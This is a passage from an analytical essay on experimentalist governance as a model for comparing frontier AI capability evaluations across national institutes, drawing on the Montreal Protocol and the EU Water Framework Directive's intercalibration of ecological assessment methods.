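# Experimentalist governance and international evaluation standards for frontier AI

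## Experimentalist governance and the problem of comparing AI evaluations

Experimentalist governance is a way of making rules when nobody yet knows which rules will work. The participants agree on a broad goal, and each pursues it by its own means. They report their results, question one another's, and together revise both the goal and the measures. Scholars of law and politics developed the idea from the late 1990s onwards, first to describe changes in American public administration, then the European Union, and later a few international regimes, such as those for fishing and the ozone layer. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because several governments now test frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and have no settled way of telling whether their results mean the same thing.

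Government institutes in two countries can both carefully test the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, yet one may report a moderate risk and the other a serious one. This can happen if they give the model different token budgets, a token being the fragment of text in which a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models' results on the same cyber tasks with different budgets. It expresses each result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model has an 80 percent chance of success. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. If both countries had decided to treat a model as dangerous once its horizon passed one hour, an institute using the smaller budget would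 clear this model and an institute using the larger one would classify it as dangerous.

Institutes already test the same models in different ways. In 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI used several benchmarks and judged the model's cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI used its own suite of narrow tasks and simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The two findings need not conflict, but comparing them requires working out how the scales relate. For a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI reported on the same preliminary cyber evaluations, which avoids the problem for those two institutes and that model.

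### What an evaluator has to choose

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") is a group of governments. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), covers one common kind of evaluation, in which software does the grading. Many of the choices it discusses also arise in other kinds.

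An evaluator first decides what to measure and picks tasks to represent it. Those tasks also limit what the evaluator can find. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite would take a person twelve hours, and in 2026 AISI found that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even on the smaller budget. An evaluator can learn from such a result that the models' time horizons are long, but hardly anything about how long they are.

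The next step is elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. The evaluator words the instructions, sets how much the model may reason, decides whether the developer's safeguards stay on, and, if the model works as an agent, chooses the software it may use. The Network also warns that different hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, but tuning too much on the questions that count towards the score inflates the result. The Network therefore advises evaluators to use a handful of questions for exploration and typically 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts and settings, and to keep 20 to 30 percent unseen until the final run.

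The scoring method can change an evaluation's result. If a model solves a certain task in one attempt out of five, an evaluator who reports the average gives it 20 percent. Another evaluator may use pass@k, which counts the task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with success rate p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 89 percent for this model with ten attempts. If the rule instead requires success in more than half of the ten attempts, the model has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. The average suits questions about ordinary use, while pass@k better reflects the situation of an attacker who can keep trying. Evaluators must also decide how to combine tests. CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability level with an approach that borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams whose questions vary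 in difficulty.

Someone must also set a threshold, the result at which a finding changes category and may trigger a duty. The Network's guide leaves out thresholds, along with every other question about how to interpret results. This usefully separates a standard for how to test from a standard for what result is acceptable. Countries can agree on how to measure alcohol in a driver's blood and still set different legal limits, and governments with different legal traditions could likewise share AI test methods while disagreeing about which findings should delay a release. The two standards are harder to separate for AI, however, because a threshold depends on the test procedure. One hour at 2.5 million tokens is a different threshold from one hour at 50 million, so a government that copies the number without the procedure may end up with a different threshold.

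Governments need comparability, the property that results from different methods mean the same thing. Identical procedures do not guarantee it, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, in which case the test partly measures the prompt. The Network therefore asks evaluators always to apply the same scoring criteria, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

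A fixed procedure also becomes outdated. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models would understate what this year's can do. For models released over the previous year, the estimated trend in cyber horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Nobody can set the right budget in advance for all subjects, let alone for models that do not exist yet. When CAISI sought comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Governments would have to make their results comparable while the methods are still changing, and the experimentalists wrote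 their theory for problems of this general kind.

### From Dewey to the European Union

The "experiment" in the name comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. Pragmatists such as Dewey treated beliefs as rules for action, which people should judge by what happens when they act on them. Simon (2012) explains in *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy* that Dewey's great worry was habit hardening into routine, so that an institution keeps the same response after circumstances change. Dewey wanted politics to take from science the practice of trying comparable variations and measuring them by criteria that the participants have agreed on. He wanted ordinary citizens to do this inquiry, without putting scientists in charge, but he was vague about what institutions would let them do it.

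In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel (1998), then both at Columbia University, kept Dewey's idea that people revise their means and ends in light of each other, learning which aims are worth having as they pursue them. They looked for institutions to put it into practice. Their organisational model came from manufacturers, at first Japanese ones. Such a firm surveys the best existing products and processes before it settles on a provisional design. Separate teams then develop the parts at the same time, and each proposes changes to the whole. Once production starts, the firm traces every breakdown to its cause. To collaborate, the teams have to show one another their work, which exposes poor performance early. Dorf and Sabel called this "learning by monitoring".

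In government, the arrangement would have Congress authorise and pay for local experiments in welfare, training or environmental protection, on condition that each locality declares its goals, proposes measures of its progress, and refines those measures by comparing them with those of other localities. Dorf and Sabel saw parts of this arrangement already at work in fields as different as nuclear safety regulation and community policing in Chicago.

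Sabel then applied the argument to Europe with the social scientist Jonathan Zeitlin. Their *Learning from Difference* (2007) found the same four-part design recurring across EU policy on energy, medicines, food safety, employment and many other areas. The member states and the EU institutions jointly set framework goals, such as full employment or "good water status", and measures for gauging them. Lower-level bodies pursue those goals as they see fit. In return, they report regularly and submit to a peer review, which compares their results with those of others using different means to the same ends. Finally, the participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures. Sabel and Zeitlin insist that these elements are functions, which many different institutions can perform. Whether a body performs peer review therefore doesn't depend on whether it uses that name, and a council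 of regulators may do so under another one.

*Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes a system in which central and local units, in some combination and together with outside stakeholders, provisionally set goals and metrics, rather than the centre setting goals for local units to carry out. Dorf and Sabel had gone further, leaving local governments broadly free to choose their own goals. In the EU, the centre still issues the authoritative framework and oversees its enforcement. But local units, which may be states, regulators, testing institutes or companies, help write the goals they will later answer for, and can reopen them if they work badly in practice. In AI evaluation, the institutes that run the tests would help decide what the tests should establish.

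### The five steps

The fullest statement for international affairs is by De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, who divide the cycle into five steps:

1. Stakeholders who broadly see the same problem discuss it together.
2. They state a framework understanding with open-ended goals.
3. Actors with knowledge of local conditions put the goals into practice, with considerable discretion to adapt them.
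4. Those actors report continuously, and their peers review the outcomes across the different settings.
5. The participants routinely re-examine goals and practices, and revise them in the light of the review.

De Búrca and her co-authors present this as an ideal type that real regimes approach but never quite match, yet they apply the name only to arrangements that have all five elements. They also decline to judge how well such regimes perform. Unlike the four-part European definition, their list makes the opening discussion a separate step and does not explicitly mention metrics in the setting of goals. Much of the disagreement over AI evaluation is about metrics, so they belong in the second step alongside the goals.

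A fishing dispute illustrates the cycle. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013), a longer companion article, describes how large tuna boats in the eastern tropical Pacific found tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them. The boats encircled both with nets, and many dolphins drowned. From 1976 the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, an intergovernmental body, organised observers to sail with the boats, count the dolphin deaths and look for ways to avoid them. Participation was minimal until 1984, when the United States began requiring countries that exported tuna to it to show that their regulation was comparable to its own. It accepted membership of the observer scheme as proof.

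After a trade threat got large numbers of observers aboard, better counting raised the estimate of dolphins killed by the non-American fleet from 40,000 to 112,000 between 1985 and 1986. The scheme also showed that crews could save many dolphins by using simple release equipment and avoiding a few bad practices, such as setting nets at sundown. The Commission interviewed fishers about what worked and taught the results in workshops. Workshop attendance rose steeply after 1988, when Congress threatened an embargo on countries whose fleets killed dolphins at a rate more than 25 percent above the American one. In 1992 the fishing states wrote this process of monitoring and learning into an agreement.

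### Penalty defaults and answering to peers

Experimentalists call such a threat a penalty default, meaning a worse outcome for parties who refuse to cooperate. The term comes from contract law, where courts apply a default rule when a contract doesn't cover some point. The usual view is that courts should choose the rule most parties would have wanted. As Sabel and Zeitlin recount, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner objected in 1989 that a rule one party dislikes may work better, because that party will speak up to escape it. For example, if a seller is liable only for foreseeable harm, a buyer with an unusual risk has a reason to disclose it, and the two can then bargain over it. The rule-maker doesn't need to know the best contract, but does need to set a default unpleasant enough that the parties reveal the information they need to write a better one.

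Sabel and Zeitlin apply the idea to regulation using the example of the Florence Forum, where the European Commission met national energy regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups to work out rules for a common electricity market. When talks stalled, the Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law. Companies and governments could neither predict nor control what would result, so a compromise in the Forum looked better to them. Unlike an ordinary sanction for breaking a rule, a penalty default can be used before the authority knows what conduct it wants, because it pushes the parties to find out.

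In the 2014 article, the default is an outcome that none of the parties favours. The tuna embargo fits that description badly, since the United States wrote it and could have accepted it. De Búrca and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that unequal power, widely held norms or a consumer boycott can work in much the same way. On this wider reading, the default only has to leave the reluctant party worse off outside the regime than inside it. Losing access to a large market is the clearest example.

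Experimentalist governance also changes how accountability works. Ordinarily a legislature or ministry sets a rule and checks whether its agents have followed it, which works only if the rule-giver knows in advance what it wants. When participants discover the goal as they pursue it, a departure from the rule may be disobedience or an improvement, and they can't tell which from the rule itself. Sabel and Zeitlin therefore replace obedience with a duty to explain, under which a local unit must justify its choices to peers who know the work well enough to judge its reasons. EU telecommunications law had a version of this duty, under which a national regulator could decline to follow a Commission recommendation but had to explain why. Similarly, an AI institute that stopped its tests at 2.5 million tokens would have to explain that limit to institutes that had gone to 50 million. It could honestly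 answer that its budget allowed no more, and the others would then know to read its result as a lower bound.

Peers can be lazy or too polite. Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review alone may fail because participants go through the motions or present their information to make themselves look good, so they pair it with penalty defaults. De Búrca and her co-authors add that outside groups may soften their criticism in exchange for access to decision makers.

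Three better-known arrangements require less of governments than an experimentalist regime does. Uniform rules specify everything at the start, which suits governments that are confident they know what works. Sabel and Zeitlin expect closely harmonised standards to produce sham compliance where national circumstances differ widely. Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's test result for its own legal purposes, and neither has to change its method. The two governments either establish beforehand that their methods are equivalent or take it on trust. Information exchange requires the least, since officials share what they have found without having to justify anything to each other. An experimentalist regime tolerates different methods, as mutual recognition does, but it obliges those who use them to defend them and to change them if the defence fails. One arrangement can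 also lead to another. Food safety authorities in the EU, the United States and elsewhere, for example, benchmark their systems against each other before they recognise them and allow expedited imports.

### When the model should work

De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel offer four hypotheses about the conditions under which experimentalist governance thrives, but acknowledge that these are not a full theory. Scholars still dispute whether the theory of experimentalist governance explains outcomes. Even so, researchers can use the hypotheses and the five steps to assess any regime that claims to be experimentalist.

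The first condition is that governments cannot write a complete set of rules and monitor compliance with them. If they can, or believe they can, they have no reason to experiment. The 2013 article gives the example of the poverty reduction strategies that international financial institutions asked of poor countries. On paper, these strategies had broad goals, local ownership and revision based on experience. But the officials at the centre were convinced they already knew the remedy, so they took little interest in what the countries reported. The countries saw this and took part only as a formality.

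The second condition is thin agreement on basics, meaning that the parties must want broadly the same outcome but be unsure how to reach it. De Búrca and her co-authors call this the "Goldilocks Zone", between too much agreement and too little.

Civil society must also take part. When central officials have limited foresight, campaign groups, firms and people on the spot are often the first to notice or solve a problem, and they have less reason than established interests to leave a comfortable bargain unchanged. Civil society here includes firms as well as campaigners, so in AI the condition would also cover developers and independent testers.

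The fourth condition is that someone can place reluctant parties under a penalty default. Without this, the model is likely to be unworkable if key actors can veto decisions or prefer to protect established interests. The leadership of the International Labour Organization, which sets global labour standards, tried broadly experimentalist reforms. Employers' associations and trade unions, which each held a veto, would not let other groups speak for workers where unions were absent, and the reforms failed.

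Sabel and Zeitlin are more optimistic. In 2007 they required only that policy makers recognise that they do not know how to reach their goals, and that no single actor can impose a solution. In 2011 they denied that success depends on any narrow set of favourable conditions. Where uncertainty is high and power is spread out but a powerful party has little to lose by staying away, their looser account predicts that a regime will form, while the stricter one predicts obstruction.

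De Búrca and colleagues attach a warning to the second condition. They think the model is unlikely to thrive when the parties are in substantial conflict over who gains and who loses, when penalty defaults are unavailable or ineffective, and when a poor response would be both very damaging and irreversible. This is presumably because a regime has to survive its failures to learn from them, and parties fighting over shares have little use for evidence about what works. The 2013 article had a different fourth condition, that the issue must not be one of high politics. Its example was the control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, for which governments turned to detailed treaties with built-in monitoring. A year later, the condition about reluctant parties had replaced it, but the danger of very damaging errors remained part of the warning. How the theory applies to frontier AI depends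 a good deal on which version one uses. A government that sees advanced models chiefly as instruments of military power puts them close to the case the 2013 article excluded, while one that sees them as a product whose safety it has to test does not.

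## The Montreal Protocol: revising ozone controls through technical panels

De Búrca and colleagues' main example of a regime with all five steps is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s scientists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning solvents, would break up there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The governments that signed agreed that this was a problem, but they did not know how large it was or whether industry could find substitutes. They first committed to halving their use of the main CFCs by about 1998. By 1992 they had replaced that target with a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996.

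### How the controls change

The treaty lists the substances it controls and sets a schedule for cutting the production and consumption of each. At least every four years, the parties must reassess these controls using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science of the atmosphere and another covers the effects of ozone loss. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reports on which uses of the controlled substances industry could give up, how soon and at what cost.

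The TEAP draws on technical committees that each cover a group of uses, such as refrigeration, foams or fire extinguishers. According to de Búrca and colleagues, formal membership is open only to users, regulators and bodies that set standards, to reduce the risk of capture. Producers take part in the working groups, which visit factories, run pilot projects and look for leaks. In a 2020 essay for Boston Review, Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor explain that the reviewers look at whole systems as well as single chemicals. A new refrigerant may be harmless to ozone but useless if the refrigerators that run on it break down or cost too much.

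Governments can act on this advice in two ways. The first, an adjustment, changes the schedule for a substance that the treaty already controls. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it. The parties used adjustments to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a phase-out by 2000, and then moved the date forward to 1996.

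The regime can revise its timetables much faster than its scope, because adding a new group of substances takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The latest amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace CFCs and their successors. HFCs do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing in 2016 to cut HFCs, and the amendment came into force in 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). That 22 countries had still not ratified after ten years is hard to reconcile with de Búrca and colleagues' description of the amendment procedure as "light".

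Sabel and Victor point out that the parties also relaxed controls, through exemptions and later deadlines, when a problem proved harder than expected. These changes are easy to miss from a distance, where the regime seems only to have tightened its controls.

### An exemption for asthma inhalers

The 1996 deadline threatened the supply of metered-dose inhalers, which used CFCs to propel asthma drugs into the lungs. A government that wanted CFCs for inhalers after the deadline had to nominate the use as essential and state how much it needed and for which year. Under criteria the parties adopted in 1992, a use was essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society required it and no feasible alternative existed. The government also had to keep emissions low and show that existing stocks were not enough.

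The committee responsible for medical uses reviewed each nomination, and the TEAP sent a recommendation to the annual meeting of the parties. Under the treaty, the governments decide on exemptions and the committees only advise, although both de Búrca and colleagues and Sabel and Victor write as if the committees themselves granted them. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because the experts never had to take political responsibility for a refusal.

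Each exemption lapsed after a stated period unless the government applied again, so every applicant had to keep explaining why it still needed CFCs. The committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country about which substitutes were safe and how quickly patients could switch. Once several firms had working alternatives, the committee gave notice that CFC inhalers would be phased out, and companies that had not invested in a replacement faced losing their market. American regulators ended sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, a very common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. The last exemptions for inhaler manufacturers covered 2015, almost twenty years after the original deadline.

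Many of the new inhalers used HFCs as their propellant. The committee had found a good solution for ozone, but the parties reopened the question when they began to consider damage to the climate as well, and the Kigali Amendment now limits HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat lists inhalers among the remaining difficulties because any new propellant must again meet strict safety standards.

### Bringing in every country

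The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading controlled substances with non-parties, unless a non-party can show that it meets the same controls. Without this rule, a country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The rule works as a penalty default because a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. De Búrca and colleagues add that, in the early years, governments threatened to impose wider trade sanctions and to withdraw financial support from former communist countries, and that the EU could penalise member states that failed to report their data.

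Developing countries had contributed little to the problem and did not want to pay for solving it. The treaty gives later deadlines to those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year when they joined. Their final deadline for CFCs was 2010 instead of 1996. The Kigali Amendment also gives developing countries more time. Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, while most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and the rest must do so in 2028.

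Rich countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers essentially all the costs of compliance in developing countries. At first it paid mainly for separate projects, which overtaxed both the fund and the governments it was helping. During the 1990s the parties began to require each recipient to set up a national ozone office, write a regulatory framework and plan its phase-out sector by sector. The fund then monitored the results. Sabel and Victor stress that this gave the parties up-to-date knowledge of what each kind of change cost, which they needed whenever they considered a tighter schedule.

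The TEAP's cost estimates do not determine how much the parties contribute. For 2027 to 2029 it estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations in November 2026. The parties agreed on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat calls adequate. That is little more than half of the TEAP's lower figure, and $335 million of it was left over from earlier years.

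### What happened to the ozone layer

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. This figure covers controlled uses and is based largely on what governments report. Air measurements provide a separate check. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that these substances have declined in the Antarctic stratosphere by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared. The decline is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades after production stops.

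The scientific panel's 2022 assessment is the latest published in full. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). According to the 2022 assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remain in place.

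A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the Antarctic. The same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger at the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

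The treaty exempts substances that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other chemicals, because experts expected this use to decline and only 0.5 percent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a *Nature Communications* study which found that feedstock use instead rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent escapes. At current rates, this could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The treaty has procedures for revisiting the exemption, but the parties must choose to use them.

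### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 had been a standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and the treaty banned it everywhere from 2010, apart from exempted uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably still making it.

They had measured its concentration at remote stations around the world. Natural processes remove about one-fiftieth of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so scientists can work out emissions from a simple balance:

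emissions = change in the total amount + total amount ÷ lifetime

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years. Old foams and refrigerators still leak it, so emissions should have been declining gradually towards zero, but the fall in concentration slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and judged that leaks from old products could not plausibly explain the rise. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source, and air samples from Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

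Two investigations pointed to China. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen Chinese foam companies had told it they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the gas using wind models and the pollution peaks measured at two stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They found that eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not locate the source of the rest because most other regions had no station close enough.

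China stepped up inspections and enforcement. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to the 2008–2012 average. The new production had therefore gone on for some five years before anyone exposed it, and largely stopped within about two years of exposure.

The treaty's reporting system could not have found this production, because firms that break the law do not declare their output, so their governments did not know to report it. Other governments reviewing the national figures would have seen nothing wrong. Scientists discovered the production because they could measure its effects without the producers' cooperation. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once a company has released it, but they have no independent access to a model that the company keeps for its own use.

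The ozone regime has not secured future measurements of this kind. Observed levels of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, are now higher than national reports imply. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded in November 2026 by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

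### Learning or favourable economics

Sabel and Victor credit the regime's success to learning under a credible threat. Governments and firms did not know at first which substitutes would work. The committees helped them find out, while the prospect of losing customers or markets made it risky to wait. In their view, the diplomats who designed the climate treaties of the 1990s misread this history. The climate regime that led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol copied Montreal's global targets and timetables but not the sector committees that made those targets achievable.

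The rival view is that the ozone problem was easier. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate from the 1980s that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. Given such estimates, a government would hardly need committees to persuade it to accept the Montreal Protocol, and they would be unlikely to persuade it to accept Kyoto.

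We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing Montreal with Kyoto, because the two treaties differed in both their institutions and their economics. The history of the substitutes is more informative. DuPont largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when American regulation began to seem unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as controls came closer. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the threat of regulation. Sabel and Victor accept that DuPont had commercial reasons to break with the rest of the industry, but its interests changed with what it expected governments to do.

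Differences between sectors are better evidence still, because the treaty and its panels were the same for all of them. Many electronics companies used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Many of the replacements were water-based cleaners or new ways of soldering that needed no cleaning, and CFC producers had little to gain from these. Companies such as AT&T and Nortel developed and shared these methods, and several large users stopped using the CFC before the 1996 deadline. The rival account is weaker here, because neither concentrated production nor the producers' profits can explain the change.

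Methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to fumigate soil, was phased out more slowly. Substitutes were often costly or less effective, and growers lobbied hard. Developed countries were due to stop most uses in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption and kept requesting them for about another decade. An expert committee reviewed these requests too and helped reduce the quantities, but it could not bring about a quick phase-out while a powerful government was defending its farmers.

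Some foam makers went back to CFC-11 after it was banned, even though they had substitutes, reportedly because it was cheaper, so favourable economics did not enforce the phase-out by themselves. Together, the cases suggest that the leading countries were willing to act and to threaten others because they stood to benefit. The panels explain much of how quickly industries found substitutes, provided that no powerful party had a strong reason to delay.

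## The Water Framework Directive: making national measurements comparable

In 2000 the European Union adopted the Water Framework Directive, which posed a harder measurement problem than the Montreal Protocol had. A tonne of CFC-11 is the same in every country, so the protocol's parties never had to argue about units. A directive is an EU law that sets a result and leaves the member states to choose how to reach it. The Water Framework Directive requires them to bring their rivers, lakes, estuaries and coastal waters to "good ecological status", which depends on the plants and animals living there. The member states had no common way to measure ecological status, so they kept their own methods and have spent two decades adjusting the thresholds so that "good" means the same condition in every country. Of the older regimes, this process, called intercalibration, comes closest to what AI institutes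 would have to do to compare their test results.

### What counts as good

The directive defines good status by comparison with nature. Biologists examine several groups of organisms: floating algae, other water plants and the algae that coat stones, fish, and the invertebrates that live on the bottom, such as insect larvae and snails. For each group they compare what they find with the reference condition, meaning what would live in that kind of water with almost no human disturbance. They express the result as an ecological quality ratio:

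ecological quality ratio = observed value ÷ reference value

If an undisturbed stream scores 40 on an index of invertebrate life and a similar stream scores 30, the second stream has a ratio of 0.75. A ratio near 1 means the water is close to its natural state, and a ratio near 0 means severe damage.

Each country divides this scale into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Water is in good status if its plants and animals differ only slightly from the reference condition. The boundary between good and moderate matters most in law, because a government has to improve any water that falls below it.

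The directive lets EU member states choose their own methods, but it tells them which organisms to examine and how to express the results, and it requires them to show that their classes are comparable. The US Clean Water Act, by contrast, sets the goal of "biological integrity" without defining it or saying how to measure it, according to *Intercalibration of aquatic ecological assessment methods in the European Union* (Poikane, Zampoukas and colleagues, 2014). The American states chose their own methods and limits, and those that set no numerical limits face no penalty.

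### Why each state built its own method

The member states had a good scientific reason to want different methods. Irish waters naturally contain few species of fish, mostly relatives of the salmon, while much of Finland and Sweden has more. An index that used the same expected number of species everywhere would classify healthy Irish waters as damaged. Countries also sampled differently, and a country that searches a larger area at each site will find more species.

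Poikane and colleagues also report a weaker reason, that some countries were unwilling to change practices they had developed before the directive. Several used different methods in different regions for the same organisms in the same type of water. A 2012 review by Sebastian Birk, an ecologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, and colleagues covered about 300 methods.

This variety gave governments an incentive to use lenient methods, because they could then declare a river good without paying for an expensive cleanup. A government's neighbours would want some assurance that it had not done this, particularly if they were paying to meet a stricter standard themselves.

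The governments and the European Commission dealt with such questions through the Common Implementation Strategy, agreed in 2001, under which national experts meet to work out how to apply the directive and write legally non-binding guidance. For intercalibration, the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated hundreds of experts in more than 50 working groups. Countries with similar waters worked together. For example, Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia compared their methods for Alpine rivers. The groups served as peer review, because each country had to show its method to specialists from other countries who knew the same kinds of rivers and used different methods.

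### From anchor sites to shared data

Under the first plan, every state would nominate sites for each type of water at the upper and lower boundaries of good status, as its own method defined them. Experts could then judge other sites by comparing them with these. By 2005 the official register held about 1,500 sites in 27 countries.

According to Poikane and colleagues, the register was of little use for the comparison because countries lacked biological data for the sites, many had not finished their assessment methods, and nobody had worked out the statistics for comparing boundaries. A more basic weakness of the plan was that each country rated only its own rivers, so a list of French and German sites on the boundary could not show whether the two countries would agree about any of them.

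The experts therefore began to collect data from sites across the whole range, from nearly natural to badly damaged. They used three kinds of comparison, depending on how much the countries already had in common:

- **The same method.** Countries that sample and assess their waters identically only have to agree on reference conditions and boundaries. Few groups could do this.
- **Different methods on the same samples.** Countries that collect the same biological data can each apply their own index to everybody's sites and compare the answers directly.
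- **Different methods translated through a common metric.** Where sampling differs, each country works out how its own index relates to a shared one that the group can calculate from everyone's data.

The official documents number these options, but the numbering varies across the literature. In the 2010 proposal for the second round of intercalibration, Option 2 is the common metric and Option 3 is the shared samples. Poikane and colleagues number them the other way round.

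### A worked comparison

That proposal, *Definition of comparability criteria for setting class boundaries* (Willby and Birk, 2010), gives the fullest account of the calculation. The calculation is easiest to follow when countries apply different methods to the same samples.

Each country first nominates benchmark sites, which must meet physical and chemical criteria the group has agreed on, such as a range of phosphate concentrations. A country can't nominate sites just because its own method rates them highly, since the benchmark would then contain the bias the group is trying to detect.

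The benchmarks allow the group to remove natural differences between countries. In Willby and Birk's example, country A's method gives its three benchmark sites ratios of 0.82, 0.87 and 0.97, so the median is 0.87. Another site in country A has a ratio of 0.54. Dividing by the median gives

0.54 ÷ 0.87 = 0.62

Country B's method gives the same site 0.65 and gives country A's benchmark sites a median of 0.80, so the normalised figure is 0.81. Both countries' normalised figures measure how far the site falls short of relatively undisturbed water in country A. Without normalisation, a country might have to move its boundary just because its rivers naturally contain fewer species.

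The two results, 0.62 and 0.81, still look very different. But the countries may not disagree about the site, because they may also have put the boundary of good status at different points on their scales. The group has to find out which points correspond. For each country in turn, it plots the normalised ratios against the average that the other countries' methods give the same sites, and fits a straight line:

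y = mx + c

Here x is the country's own ratio, y is the average of the other countries' ratios, m is the slope and c is the intercept. The average leaves out the country under test because its method would otherwise be partly compared with itself.

Some methods fail at this stage. A country's results must correlate with the others' at a significance level of 0.001, meaning that chance would produce so strong a relationship at most once in a thousand times. Willby and Birk also want the slope to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. If a method fails the correlation test, the country can try to improve it, for example by changing the weight of its components. If it still fails, the group must exclude it. Such a method probably measures something different from the others, so moving its boundary would not help.

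For the methods that pass, the line translates each national boundary to the common scale. Suppose country A's line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.02, and its boundary between good and moderate is at a normalised ratio of 0.60. (These three numbers are invented for illustration.) On the common scale, the boundary is at

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.50

In one of Willby and Birk's illustrations, the countries' average boundary is 0.57, and the acceptable band runs from 0.52 to 0.62. Country A is therefore too lenient. To find out how far it must move, the group runs the calculation backwards from the bottom of the band:

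(0.52 − 0.02) ÷ 0.8 = 0.625

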